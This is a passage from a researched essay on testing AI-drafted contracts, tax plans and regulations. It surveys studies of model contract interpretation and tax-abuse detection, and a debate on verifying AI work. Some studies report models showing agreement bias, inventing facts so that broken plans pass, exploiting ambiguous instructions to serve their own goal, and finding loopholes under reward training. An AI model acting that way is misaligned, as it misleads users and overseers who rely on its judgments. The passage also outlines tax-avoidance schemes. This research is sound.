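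Hoffman accepts part of this in his blog post *Contract MadLibs* (2026), conceding that matching past rulings did not answer the critics. A court can hold that "flood" includes water from a man-made source, and that ruling binds the parties, but it does not prove that they meant the word that way.

The objection matters less to a reviewer who only wants to predict a ruling, because the ruling will show whether the prediction was right, though often years later. Past rulings are still an imperfect test set. Famous ones may be in a model's training data, and parties tend to settle disputes whose outcome is easy to predict, so the cases that reach a judge are unusually hard.

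Some clauses may not have a single correct reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses Judge Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case, and notes that asking such a question assumes one correct answer exists. If a clause supports two readings, a reviewer needs to know about both, but a confident answer gives only one.

### Recovering a hidden clause

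Arbel and Hoffman (2026) answered the critics by creating a ground truth. In *Generative Gap Filling*, they took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed to, and wrote a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose between four possible outcomes. The correct outcome was the one the hidden clause provided for.

The first test used three contracts: a rapper's deal with a talent agency, an injured worker's agreement with a law firm, and a tea company's order for plastic bottles. Guessing would score 25%. The 465 members of the public scored 55%, and the 48 lawyers and judges scored about 59%. Six leading models from early 2026, each run 20 times, averaged 88%.

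The bottle contract was the hardest for both lawyers and models. The tea company forecast that it would need an extra 110,000 bottles, the manufacturer made them, and the tea company refused to take them. The hidden clause made the buyer pay for bottles produced based on a forecast. Only 37.5% of the lawyers chose that answer, compared with 61.6% of the public. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the buyer owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is a common arrangement. The models chose the right answer in 84 of 120 runs, but in all 84 they were then wrong about what price the manufacturer could charge, nearly always picking the ordinary contract price from elsewhere in the document.

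The models might have been relying on what such contracts usually provide, so the researchers also gave them only the title. Their accuracy was 63 percentage points above chance with the contract, and it fell to 68%, or 43 points above chance, with only the title. About two-thirds of their margin over chance therefore came from general expectations and one-third from the text.

In another version, the researchers rewrote each contract to favour the other side, and accuracy fell to 60%. In *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman calls the models' changed predictions incorrect, which implies that the original clause still counted as the right answer. If so, the models kept giving the original answer about 60% of the time even though the rest of the contract now favoured the other side. The 60% figure would then measure how often the models kept their answer more than how well they predicted.

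The result held up on 119 more contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, on which the same six models averaged 87%. They scored 98% on promissory notes, which are highly standardized, but 61% on indemnification provisions. Arbel and Hoffman also had a model label whether each hidden clause followed or reversed the usual market or legal rule. Accuracy was 94% on clauses that followed the rule and 60% on those that reversed it.

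This is good evidence that models can often recover what the parties agreed, but weaker evidence that they can predict a ruling, because no one argued the other side and no judge ruled. The task may also be easier than filling a real gap. In the rapper's contract, another section provided that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission, so the contract still contained part of the answer. If the parties never thought of a problem, they may have left no such clue.

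### How much the answers move

A reviewer who asks a model to interpret a clause needs to know whether asking the question slightly differently would change the answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways. Some questions asked whether the customer was covered. Others reversed the order of the options or asked whether the model disagreed with a statement. The verdict should have stayed the same, since only the form of the question changed, but it changed at least once in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

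That number understates the models' consistency, because one odd answer out of nine counts as a failure, and many people would be confused by a question such as whether they disagree that someone is *not* covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdict was unanimous in only 33% of cases. Three of the small models gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes, whatever the facts. GPT-4 was much steadier, giving the same verdict for at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 disputes.

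The researchers also had verdicts from more than 1,300 people. GPT-4's output predicted the majority view in at most 83% of disputes, using a cut-off chosen with those people's answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one dispute, an artist filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint ruined the walls below. The policy covered a sudden flow of water from "an internal source, such as a burst pipe". GPT-4 strongly favoured the artist, but only 17% of people did.

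These models are now old, and most were small even for their time. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in wording but still did not match people's judgments well. A model that answers more consistently is easier to use, but its answers may be consistently wrong about how people read a policy.

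The legal scholar Jonathan Choi (not the Choi who studied bond contracts) generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's first paper and concluded that off-the-shelf models were unreliable judges. Defending their method, Arbel and Hoffman used his reported figures to recalculate how often GPT-4.1's verdict would have flipped. The rate was at most 3% of paraphrases in two disputes, 2–9% in a third, and 28–52% and 31–47% in the other two. Their calculation supports both sides, because the model was dependable on some contracts and not on others. A reviewer should therefore rephrase the question many times before trusting a verdict.

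Human readers vary too. In another part of Choi's study, people and models answered questions about the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculated that a typical person's answer was 21–23 percentage points from the human average. The three models tested were 20–24 points from it, so they were about as good a guide to public opinion as one person picked at random.

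For most commercial contracts, a judge's reading matters most. In Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), most models' judgments about consumer contracts were closer to the public's than to legal professionals'. That may help with an insurance policy, which courts often read as a customer would, but it could mislead a reviewer predicting how a commercial judge will read a merger agreement.

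### A simulated dispute

A reviewer could combine these ideas by inventing a dispute and having models argue and decide it. All figures in the following example are invented.

A frozen-food company wants a contract with a warehouse. Before any drafting starts, it records in a private note that it must be free to leave if it cannot get its stock out for two days. An AI model then writes this clause:

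> The Customer may terminate without charge if the warehouse is unavailable for more than 48 hours in any month.

The clause works for a fire or a flood. The evaluator uses a model that did not write the contract to generate a dispute that the wording fails to settle. In this dispute, a ransomware attack locks the loading system for four days. The freezers run normally, but no truck can collect anything. The company terminates the contract, and the warehouse demands a $2 million fee.

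One model argues for the company that a warehouse is useless to a customer who cannot get its goods back. Another argues for the warehouse that the building was open, powered and cold, and that the customer could have asked for a right to end the contract over computer failures. Five interpreters then rule on the case 20 times each. The evaluator varies the order of the arguments and the phrasing of the facts, and tells the interpreters which country's law applies but does not show them the private note.

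The evaluator repeats the exercise with two other drafts. One defines "unavailable" as a temperature above −18 °C. The other lets the customer leave if it "cannot collect its goods for more than 48 hours, for any reason outside its control".

| Draft | Rulings for the company, by interpreter | Average match with the note | Spread (highest minus lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unavailable", undefined | 95%, 90%, 60%, 35%, 20% | 60% | 75 points |
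| "Unavailable" defined by temperature | 5%, 5%, 5%, 0%, 0% | 3% | 5 points |
| "Cannot collect its goods" | 100%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 90% | 95% | 10 points |

The intended ruling, recorded in the private note, is in the company's favour, so the third draft is the best. The spread of the rulings is not enough to judge a draft by, because the interpreters agree almost perfectly on the temperature draft but give it a meaning the company did not want. With the first draft, the warehouse wins 40% of the rulings. If a court were also 40% likely to side with the warehouse, its claim would be worth about $800,000 before legal costs, which is more than enough to make threatening a lawsuit worthwhile.

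The evaluator should also keep each interpreter's figure, because the average may not show whether the problem with a clause is that each interpreter is unsure or that they disagree with each other. The first draft would have the same average if all five interpreters had ruled for the company 60% of the time. Each would then be unsure, whereas in the table some are nearly certain of opposite answers.

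The private note will not cover every dispute. The company may have had no view about the others, so there may be no intended meaning to match. The spread is still informative, and the evaluator can ask the company what it wants before it signs. One dispute is far too few, so the evaluator should try many and report the worst results as well as the average.

### When the whole panel is wrong

The percentages in the table are not chances of winning in court. Twenty rulings from one model are far less independent than rulings from 20 judges, and even five different models may have learned from much the same text.

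Suppose each of five interpreters is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong in about 6% of disputes, and all five would be wrong in 0.03%. But if they are all wrong about the same disputes, the whole panel is wrong 20% of the time, and adding more interpreters of the same kind does not help.

The experiment with 119 contracts shows that real models' errors are far from independent. Each of the six models was wrong about 13% of the time. If their errors were independent, the chance that all six would miss even one of the 119 contracts would be less than one in a thousand. All six missed the same five contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer.

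Agreement among the models was still informative. All six gave the same answer on 89 contracts and were right on 87 of them (98%). But all six missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a market or legal rule. The reported averages imply that only about 22 of the 119 clauses did so, which means that all the models failed on nearly a quarter of these unusual clauses. If someone has negotiated an exception to the normal rule, a unanimous panel that reads the contract as a normal one is therefore little reassurance.

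A panel of models can also understate how much human experts would disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Where the grading rules were silent on a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings. Twenty-two models matched or came near the majority's reading. Only one came close to the minority's, and it was inconsistent. In a contract dispute, a court might adopt the minority reading.

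Using models from different developers should help a little, though the six models in the contract experiment already came from six developers. Including a few lawyers and testing the panel on hidden clauses that break the usual rule would probably help more. If the panel fails on those clauses, the evaluator knows not to rely on it for unusual terms.

The parties could make a later ruling easier to predict by choosing the interpreter themselves. Arbel and Hoffman propose a "choice of model" clause, which names a model whose reading a court should take into account. Before signing, both sides could ask that model about possible disputes and revise the contract if they dislike the answers. Some courts might not accept such a clause. A party might also search for wording that leads the named model to favour that party but that a human reader would not notice. Arbel and Hoffman also suggest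 that the clause should cover the model's successors unless the contract fixes the version, so the answers could change after signing.

### Waiting for real cases

Court decisions on contracts known to be drafted by AI would be the most direct evidence. For now, though, we could learn little about quality from even a complete list of them, because the data are right-censored, like the bug records. The Krafton ruling came almost four and a half years after the parties signed. At that pace, a contract drafted by AI in mid-2025 would reach a ruling around the end of 2029, when the AI that drafted it would be long out of date.

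Many disputes over AI-drafted contracts will never be counted, because parties settle, arbitrators usually decide in private, and judges have little reason to ask who or what wrote a clause. A shortage of rulings against these contracts would therefore be weak evidence that they are good. It would also be hard to conclude from a few dramatic failures that they are bad without knowing how many contracts AI had drafted and how often comparable human-drafted ones fail.

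Cases that mention AI should also be sorted by what the AI was used for. Two of them did not test a clause that AI had drafted. In one, Krafton's chief executive used ChatGPT to attack a contract. In the other, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a petitioner alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write parts of a decision. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 on jurisdictional grounds, without considering that allegation.

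## Tax plans and regulations under hostile reading

In tax, each side attacks a text the other wrote, whereas the two sides of a contract argue over the same text. Lawmakers write the tax code, and advisers search it for combinations of rules that reduce a client's bill. The advisers turn what they find into a plan, and the tax authority looks for a reason to reject it. Both attacks take the same skill, so a model that can find a gap in the law for an adviser can also find it for the authority.

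*Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) describes a 1974 ruling by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, that set a company's *basis* in some shares (the amount tax law treats as their cost) at zero. A low basis normally hurts the taxpayer because it increases the taxable gain when the shares are sold. But another part of the tax code taxed American companies when a foreign subsidiary used its cash to acquire shares in the group's US companies, and it measured the taxable amount by the subsidiary's basis. The accounting firm PwC saw that a zero basis would mean zero tax, and marketed a plan that combined the ruling with this provision. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the plan came to light, so the flaw lasted 32 years if measured like a software bug, from writing to repair.

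Van Durme and colleagues distinguish tax *planning*, which a court would uphold, from tax *avoidance*, which it would not. (*Evasion* is separate and usually involves fraud, such as lying to the tax authority.) On this definition, nobody can be certain whether a new plan is planning or avoidance until a court rules, so clients pay advisers to predict the ruling.

### Tax opinions as forecasts

American advisers put these predictions in writing, using a conventional scale:

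| Level of opinion | Rough chance that a court would uphold the plan | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | 20% | Can prevent a penalty if the taxpayer discloses the position (tax shelters excepted) |
| Substantial authority | 40% | Can prevent a penalty without disclosure |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Generally the minimum before a paid preparer signs a return that uses a tax shelter |
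| Should | 70–75% | Reassures investors and lenders in large deals |
| Will | 90–95% | The adviser sees no serious risk |

Only the 50% figure comes from official rules. The others are customs of the profession, and firms differ over them.

A "reasonable basis" opinion therefore means that the plan would probably lose. Clients still find it useful because it can help them avoid the penalty, which is usually 20% of the unpaid tax. An adviser may honestly say a plan has a reasonable basis while expecting a court to reject it, so anyone who asks a model whether a plan "works" needs to specify which level they mean.

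All these percentages assume that the position is challenged. Treasury regulations do not allow an adviser to count the chance of avoiding an audit in a position's favor. The forecasts are hard to check by counting how many plans with a "should" opinion won in court. Advisers keep their opinions confidential, and the plans that reach a court are a biased sample because the authority picks the cases it wants to fight.

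### When the verdict never comes

The IRS audits well under 1% of individual tax returns, though it audits people with very large incomes far more often. The usual three-year limit also rules out many challenges. It extends to six years if the taxpayer leaves out income worth more than a quarter of the amount reported. If the taxpayer fails to disclose required details of a *listed transaction*, a type of plan the IRS has publicly identified as abusive, the period stays open until about a year after the IRS receives them.

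The expected cost of a challenge, ignoring interest and legal fees, is

*a* × (1 − *q*) × (*T* + *F*).

Suppose a tax plan saves a client $1 million, and the penalty if it fails is $200,000. There is a 10% chance that the tax authority examines the plan in time, and a 30% chance that a court would uphold it. The expected cost of the tax and penalty is 0.10 × 0.70 × $1.2 million, or $84,000. The plan will probably fail if it is challenged, yet on average it leaves the client more than $900,000 better off before fees.

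Survival is very weak evidence that such a plan is good. Out of 1,000 plans, the authority examines 100 and defeats 70. Of the 930 that survive, 630 would have lost if examined, so the share of bad plans falls only from 70% to 68%. In the earlier software example, a quiet year reduced the chance of a flaw from 30% to 18%, because half the flaws came to light within the year.

The time limit also makes tax different from software. An old bug remains dangerous as long as people run the program, but once the limit for a given year has passed, the tax that a bad plan saved in that year is generally safe. A client might reasonably call the plan a success, but an evaluator judging the legal reasoning should record it as untested.

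Verdicts on tax plans, when they come, can be very late. Investment funds used *basket options* (options on a collection of securities) to postpone tax on their gains and to turn short-term gains into long-term ones, which are taxed at lower rates. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the IRS classified these as listed transactions in 2015, and the US Tax Court sided with the IRS on a series of ten of them in April 2025. Another widely used plan may be earlier in the same process. Natarajan (2026), in *Tax-slashing strategy popularized by largest hedge fund faces IRS crackdown*, reported a sign in September that the authorities were preparing to act against a method, popularized by the investment firm AQR, for cutting wealthy people's tax on ordinary income.

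### Thirty-six plans with one broken step

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests whether models can recognize a bad plan, using 36 known American tax plans. Of these, 29 came from the IRS's list of abusive transactions, four from court cases, two from publicized flaws in the 2017 tax act and one from an IRS news release. Public sources leave out details a taxpayer would need, so tax lawyers reconstructed each plan step by step. Each plan took at least nine hours of expert time, and many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour.

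Each file contains the relevant legal texts, the client's situation, the goals, the steps of the plan and an expert's argument that the steps achieve the goals. It also contains one altered step that makes the plan fail. In one plan, the original step gives an American taxpayer control of a trust's assets. The altered version gives that control to a foreign person, so the American gets no tax benefit.

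The researchers asked about each plan in two ways. One question was whether it was correct that the plan met its goals. The other was whether this was at least *viable*, which they intended to match the "reasonable basis" standard. The results, out of 36, were as follows:

| Model | Original plans: viable | Original plans: correct | Original plans: correct, with the expert's argument | Altered plans: viable | Altered plans: correct |
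|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 26 | 29 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 22 | 33 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 31 | 27 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 26 | 33 | 31 | 11 |

A tax expert would have rejected every altered plan on both questions. The models often accepted them as viable, which Blair-Stanek and colleagues interpret as *agreement bias*, a tendency to accept that a proposal works when it does not. Some models invented facts that would let a flawed plan succeed. The wording of the question may have contributed, since asking whether something is potentially viable "even if it is not necessarily correct" encourages a yes.

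The zeros in the last column aren't a measurement, because the researchers kept revising the altered steps, and ruling out the invented facts, until o3, Claude and Gemini accepted none of the 36 as correct. They did not tune the steps for Llama, a smaller model without step-by-step reasoning, and it accepted 11. The "viable" answers are better evidence because the researchers did not look at them while revising.

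Claude called 22 of the original plans correct when it saw only the law and the steps, and 33 when it also saw the expert's argument. An adviser's memorandum is the same kind of argument, so a reviewer who gives it to the model may just get the adviser's view back. Gemini, however, became more sceptical when it saw the argument. The researchers had also improved the arguments by answering the three models' objections, which makes them unusually persuasive to those models. These columns have no agreed right answer, but most of the plans come from the IRS's list of abusive transactions, so a strict reviewer might have rejected more of them.

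Even a moderate agreement bias matters when most proposals are bad. Suppose an adviser generates 1,000 plans, of which 300 work, and the models approve the broken ones as often as they approved the altered plans. o3 would approve about 292 of the working plans and 233 of the broken ones, so only 56% of the plans it approved would work. For Claude, the figure would be 43%.

The researchers also had models grade whole plans on a scale from 0 to 3 and compared the grades with a tax expert's. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude. Claude never gave a 0, and it graded half of the plans higher than the expert did. Grading was much more reliable when models only had to fill in one missing step of a known plan. On that task, an automatic grader that could see the original step reached a correlation of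 0.89 with a human grader. New plans are much harder to grade because nobody has a correct answer to compare them with.

### Newer models

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on the leading models of late 2026. Outsiders cannot easily run the tests because the researchers released only five of the 36 plans. They withheld the rest to keep them out of training data and away from people who want to avoid tax, though other researchers can apply for access.

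Newer tax benchmarks mostly ask ordinary questions. Vals AI archived *TaxEval* (2026) because scores had stopped improving, with the top score at about 80%. Another Vals AI test, with 193 questions, deducts up to 30% of an answer's score if its citations do not lead to real sources. This penalty deters invented authorities, but a tax plan can cite only real law and still fail.

The closest recent result concerns much simpler cases. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) gave six models short descriptions of taxpayers and asked for the tax due, or no answer if the facts did not determine one. Some descriptions had been altered to contradict themselves, for instance by stating that a couple filed both jointly and separately. In 63–76% of these altered cases, the four most accurate models, which included GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2.5, ignored the contradiction and returned the answer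 to the original case. Asked only to check whether the facts were consistent, the same models caught 75–83% of the contradictions.

Adding that check made the models decline to answer 70–83% of the contradictory cases and reduced their accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points. A reviewer can therefore find more faults by asking a model only to look for them. But two contradictory statements are much easier to spot than a legal step that fails because of one phrase in a long statute, so the gain may be smaller on real tax plans.

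*IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that the agency's preliminary guidelines of June 2026 call on firms to exercise due diligence on AI outputs. Given these results, asking a second model whether the first one's plan looks viable would be weak diligence.

### A new plan from o1-preview

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also asked two models from 2024 to write plans from scratch, giving them only the legal texts, the client's situation and the goals. The expert gave the top grade to 11 of 36 plans by OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of 36 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A plan could get the top grade without matching the known one if it worked under the supplied texts and made basic economic sense.

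One of o1-preview's successful plans appears to be new. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier description of it. In outline, several parties share an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, so one must lose about as much as the other gains. The parties change their shares between the loss and the gain, so that one taxpayer gets most of the loss and the others get most of the gain.

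A tax expert judged that this plan, the researchers' most striking example, works, but no court has considered it. The same researchers, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), later called it "probably a loser in court" in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* and thought that a taxpayer would probably have to report it to the IRS. Both assessments can be right, because the expert graded the plan against a short selection of legal texts, while a judge can apply all of tax law. A top grade in this experiment therefore does not predict that a plan would win in court.

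### Searching a draft law for loopholes

Lawmakers could run the same kind of search before a law takes effect. Van Durme and colleagues proposed software for this in 2022, also called Shelter Check. A judge's clerk, a congressional aide or an IRS lawyer would submit a draft, and the program would look for ways to combine it with existing law to reduce tax. Tax lawyers would discard the implausible results, and the drafters would then change the wording. With such software in 1974, the IRS could have limited or dropped its ruling on zero basis.

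Checking one new text for loopholes takes far less work than searching all existing law. With 100,000 existing texts, a new one can form 100,000 pairs, whereas the existing texts can form about 5 billion pairs among themselves, or about 167 trillion combinations if a plan needs three texts. No program would try them all, but the difference in scale explains why the best time to search is before a text is adopted. It also explains why Van Durme and colleagues worry more about missed loopholes than about false alarms, since tax lawyers are good at rejecting a bad plan but poor at foreseeing a new one.

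Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a working prototype for one famous case, the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich". Multinational companies used this arrangement for about 20 years to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The prototype works as follows:

1. People translate selected company and tax laws into formal rules that a computer can execute.
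2. The program starts with an American company that owns a patent. It tries sequences of legal moves, such as creating a subsidiary in another country or licensing the patent to it.
3. For every company structure that operates in all four of the chosen markets, it calculates the profit after tax. Sales in each country are fixed, so any difference between structures comes from tax and set-up costs.
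4. It ranks the structures by profit. If the law treated equivalent businesses alike, the profits would be nearly equal. A sudden drop in the ranking suggests that the structures above it share a loophole.
5. It counts which laws the most profitable structures rely on, then searches for the features that they have in common.

Two Dutch provisions appeared about 2.9 times per structure in the most profitable group and at most 0.6 times in the other groups. The common features included an Irish company managed from Bermuda that licensed the patent to a Dutch company. This arrangement is the core of the real scheme.

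The search was automatic, but the researchers already knew the scheme and chose which laws to translate. Finding an unknown loophole would require translating far more law, and the language models they tried were not reliable enough to translate it. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) also recommends using language models for translation and formal logic for the final check. In that study, GPT-4o detected a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompts.

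Other researchers have let models read the law directly. Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to plant serious flaws in real legislation, such as a slightly narrower definition that made a range of harmful conduct legal. Each puzzle took an expert 3–10 hours. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 10% of them, with a margin of error of more than 13 percentage points. That score is from mid-2025 and is probably far out of date. The method remains useful because the examiners know where the flaw is, as they do with the altered tax plans.

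Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, got better results by training a model to earn a reward. They rebuilt 32 real sets of rules as they stood before lawmakers, courts or companies closed known loopholes. The model proposed strategies and was rewarded for doing well under the rules, for example by getting a traveller to the right city cheaply. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the system patched the rules and training continued. The model's strategies matched 61% of the real amendments. One airline strategy, which included booking a connecting flight through the passenger's real destination and skipping the last leg, matched nine of the ten amendments to the airline rules.

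Training may explain less of the 61% than it seems to, since sampling the same number of answers from the untrained model matched 54%. Many of these loopholes are also famous, so the model may have read about them. Liu and colleagues are right to treat the output as hypotheses for human experts to verify. Still, advance notice of roughly half its future amendments would be useful to a legislature.

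Models can exploit a gap without this kind of training. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal and an ambiguous instruction that conflicted with it. The stronger models often noticed the ambiguity and chose the reading that served their goal. The approach also extends beyond tax. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) catalogues strategies companies might use to get around the European Union's AI Act.

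### Regulations drafted with AI

In the United States, an agency usually publishes a draft regulation, invites public comments, and must respond to the significant ones. Opponents can therefore point out faults before the rule takes effect, and a court may later overturn it if the agency ignored an important objection.

Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* that the IRS and the Treasury are receiving an overwhelming number of comments, many of them generated by AI. Thousands of repetitive comments could easily hide the one that identifies a real loophole. An agency might use a model to sort them, but if the model filters out a serious objection, opponents can use that against the agency in court.

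ProPublica reported a 20-minute target for drafts at the Department of Transportation. The target is odd because writing the text is seldom the hard part. To defend a rule, an agency also needs evidence, an explanation of its choices and answers to its critics. A model can help with all of these, but a fluent explanation written after the decision may not match the agency's real reasons, and opponents will look for any mismatch.

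In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. An agency defending an AI-drafted rule now has to persuade the court that its reading of the statute is the best one, not just a plausible one.

### Rejecting literal compliance

Lawmakers will miss some loopholes however carefully they search. Many tax systems therefore let a court reject a plan that follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. The American rule grew out of *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory created a company, moved valuable shares into it and dissolved it within days so that she would receive the shares at a lower tax rate. The Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the literal steps of a corporate reorganization, but held that no real reorganization had occurred.

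Congress put the resulting *economic substance* doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The penalty for failing either requirement is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. An adviser's favourable opinion is no defence against the penalty.

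Other countries have a *general anti-avoidance rule* that applies across much of their tax law. Canada has had one since 1988. Britain's, from 2013, covers arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". This test is hard for the tax authority to meet, because it must show that no reasonable person could defend the plan as reasonable. Lawmakers also attach narrower anti-abuse rules to particular provisions. Pillsbury describes an investment that advisers designed to pass a numerical test of how far two holdings overlap. Although it passed, the IRS could still use an anti-abuse rule to treat the holdings as overlapping.

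These doctrines change what a reviewer has to predict:

chance of success = chance that the literal argument succeeds × chance that no anti-avoidance rule then defeats the plan.

If a plan has an 80% chance of succeeding on the wording of the law and a 40% chance of surviving an anti-avoidance rule, its overall chance is 32%. An adviser who considered only the wording would give a "should" opinion for a plan that falls short of "substantial authority". The plan from o1-preview is vulnerable to an anti-avoidance rule because its two bets cancel out and leave the parties with little except a tax saving.

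The main objection to rules against abuse is that they make tax law uncertain. People should be able to work out what they owe before they act, but these rules let officials and judges decide afterwards that following the written law was not enough. Honest businesses may abandon useful transactions because they cannot be sure a judge will accept them. A tax authority may also be tempted to use a vague power instead of asking the legislature to fix a badly drafted law.

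Defenders reply that the uncertainty falls mainly on people who deliberately plan close to the line. A shop that deducts its rent need not worry about the economic substance doctrine. They also argue that precise rules provide less certainty than they seem to, because legislatures have to keep adding new ones, and each can interact with the rest. The experiment by Liu and colleagues offers some support for this. The models' patches often blocked the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism in place. In the five environments where training was extended to 100 rounds, the model was still finding loopholes at the end. Human drafters might write better patches, but they would be slower.

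The reply is strongest for artificial schemes and weaker where the legislature created the benefits. In *Summa Holdings*, business owners combined two tax breaks that Congress had enacted decades apart, one for exporters and one for retirement savings. The IRS tried to recharacterize the payments, but a federal appeals court allowed the tax savings because Congress had explicitly provided for both breaks. The owners could not easily have predicted from a general rule which way the case would go. Searching the draft retirement law for such combinations in 1997 would have been a better remedy, since Congress could have forbidden this one in a single sentence.

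An anti-avoidance rule can't help if the tax authority never sees the plan. Van Durme and colleagues therefore proposed requiring taxpayers to report any strategy found with AI tools that are not available to the general public. They were thinking of a large accounting firm with private software. The plan from o1-preview would not have had to be reported under this rule, because anyone could subscribe to the model.

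## Hostile review before release

A company about to rely on an AI-written program or contract can first pay someone to attack it as an opponent would. People or models look for flaws in the draft, someone else checks the flaws they report, and the author fixes the real ones. The method depends on checking reported flaws, which is often easy, rather than proving that the draft has none, which is hard.

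### One bad input against all inputs

An output is safe if the loss *L(x)* is tolerable for every *x* that an opponent could choose, and flawed if the loss is intolerable for even one. A reviewer who claims to have found a flaw can name that *x* for anyone to try, but no single *x* can prove that an output is safe.

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike applied this to supervising models in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Leike argued that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real. OpenAI tried the idea in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that looked for mistakes in ChatGPT's code. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself.

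Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write but is quick to check. But a quick check covers only ordinary use. Nobody can confirm by browsing the site that private messages are hidden from other users.

### Wentworth and Christiano on checking

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth challenged the common belief that checking work is easier than producing it. He traced the belief to NP, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are, roughly by definition, easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will stop.

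Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback, replied that the belief comes from everyday life. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit. If a client can't tell whether a contractor's program will ever stop, the client can send it back and ask for one that obviously does.

The response was that this works badly against an adversary, who will look for a program that fools the client. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, because a security check has to hold for every input.

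Christiano agreed about arbitrary software and attributed the difficulty to the "position of the interior": a defender has to spread their effort over everything, while an attacker can hide a flaw in one place. But it is quite easy in practice to verify a *correct claim* that code has a security problem, and AI systems can make those claims. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

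One commenter objected that fixing whatever the AI reports, and then asking again, never shows that the software is safe, because people also need a reason to believe the AI when it reports nothing. An earlier comment by Christiano partly answers this. He argued that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught", and that checkable pieces of work still help people write secure software. This is a good answer when an author submits a lot of work and fears exposure, but it is less reassuring to a lender with a single loan agreement, who loses the money if the review misses the flaw.

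Another reply was that people would not notice the counterexamples Christiano wanted, because a flaw that is hard to recognize usually goes unseen. Not having seen any is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Jury trials, which are notoriously unreliable, suggest that ordinary people can miss a real hole in an argument even after a lawyer points it out.

Christiano answered that some flaws are harder to confirm than others, so one can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, someone whose reasoning nobody can follow can still demonstrate a flaw by attacking the system. He had also looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide bad behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone showed them. Another commenter noted that juries might be unreliable because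 courts explain the rules badly or because jurors ignore them.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says the main difference between his and Christiano's views of AI is whether checking is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate a great deal.

### When the claimed flaw is disputed

Christiano's argument is strongest for code that an attacker can run. For example, anyone testing an attack on a smart contract can check whether it moves the money. But running an attack shows only what a program does, and someone still has to decide whether it should do that. When curl's developers rejected most of OSS Scanner's reports, the disagreement could have been as much about what curl should guarantee its users as about how it behaves.

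Contracts come close to providing the example Christiano asked for. If a reviewer had warned Argentina in 1999 that a court might read the pari passu clause as a promise of equal payment, most people in the market would probably have called the warning a false alarm, since most of them thought that reading was wrong even after a New York court adopted it. The flaw would still have been hard to confirm after the reviewer pointed it out.

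A client doesn't always have to settle whether a flaw is real. If there is a 5% chance that a court would accept a reading that costs the client $10 million, the expected loss is $500,000. A clarifying sentence that costs $5,000 to negotiate is therefore worth adding even if most lawyers reject the reading. However, the other side will learn about the weakness from the request, and may refuse the change or charge for it.

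### A review, step by step

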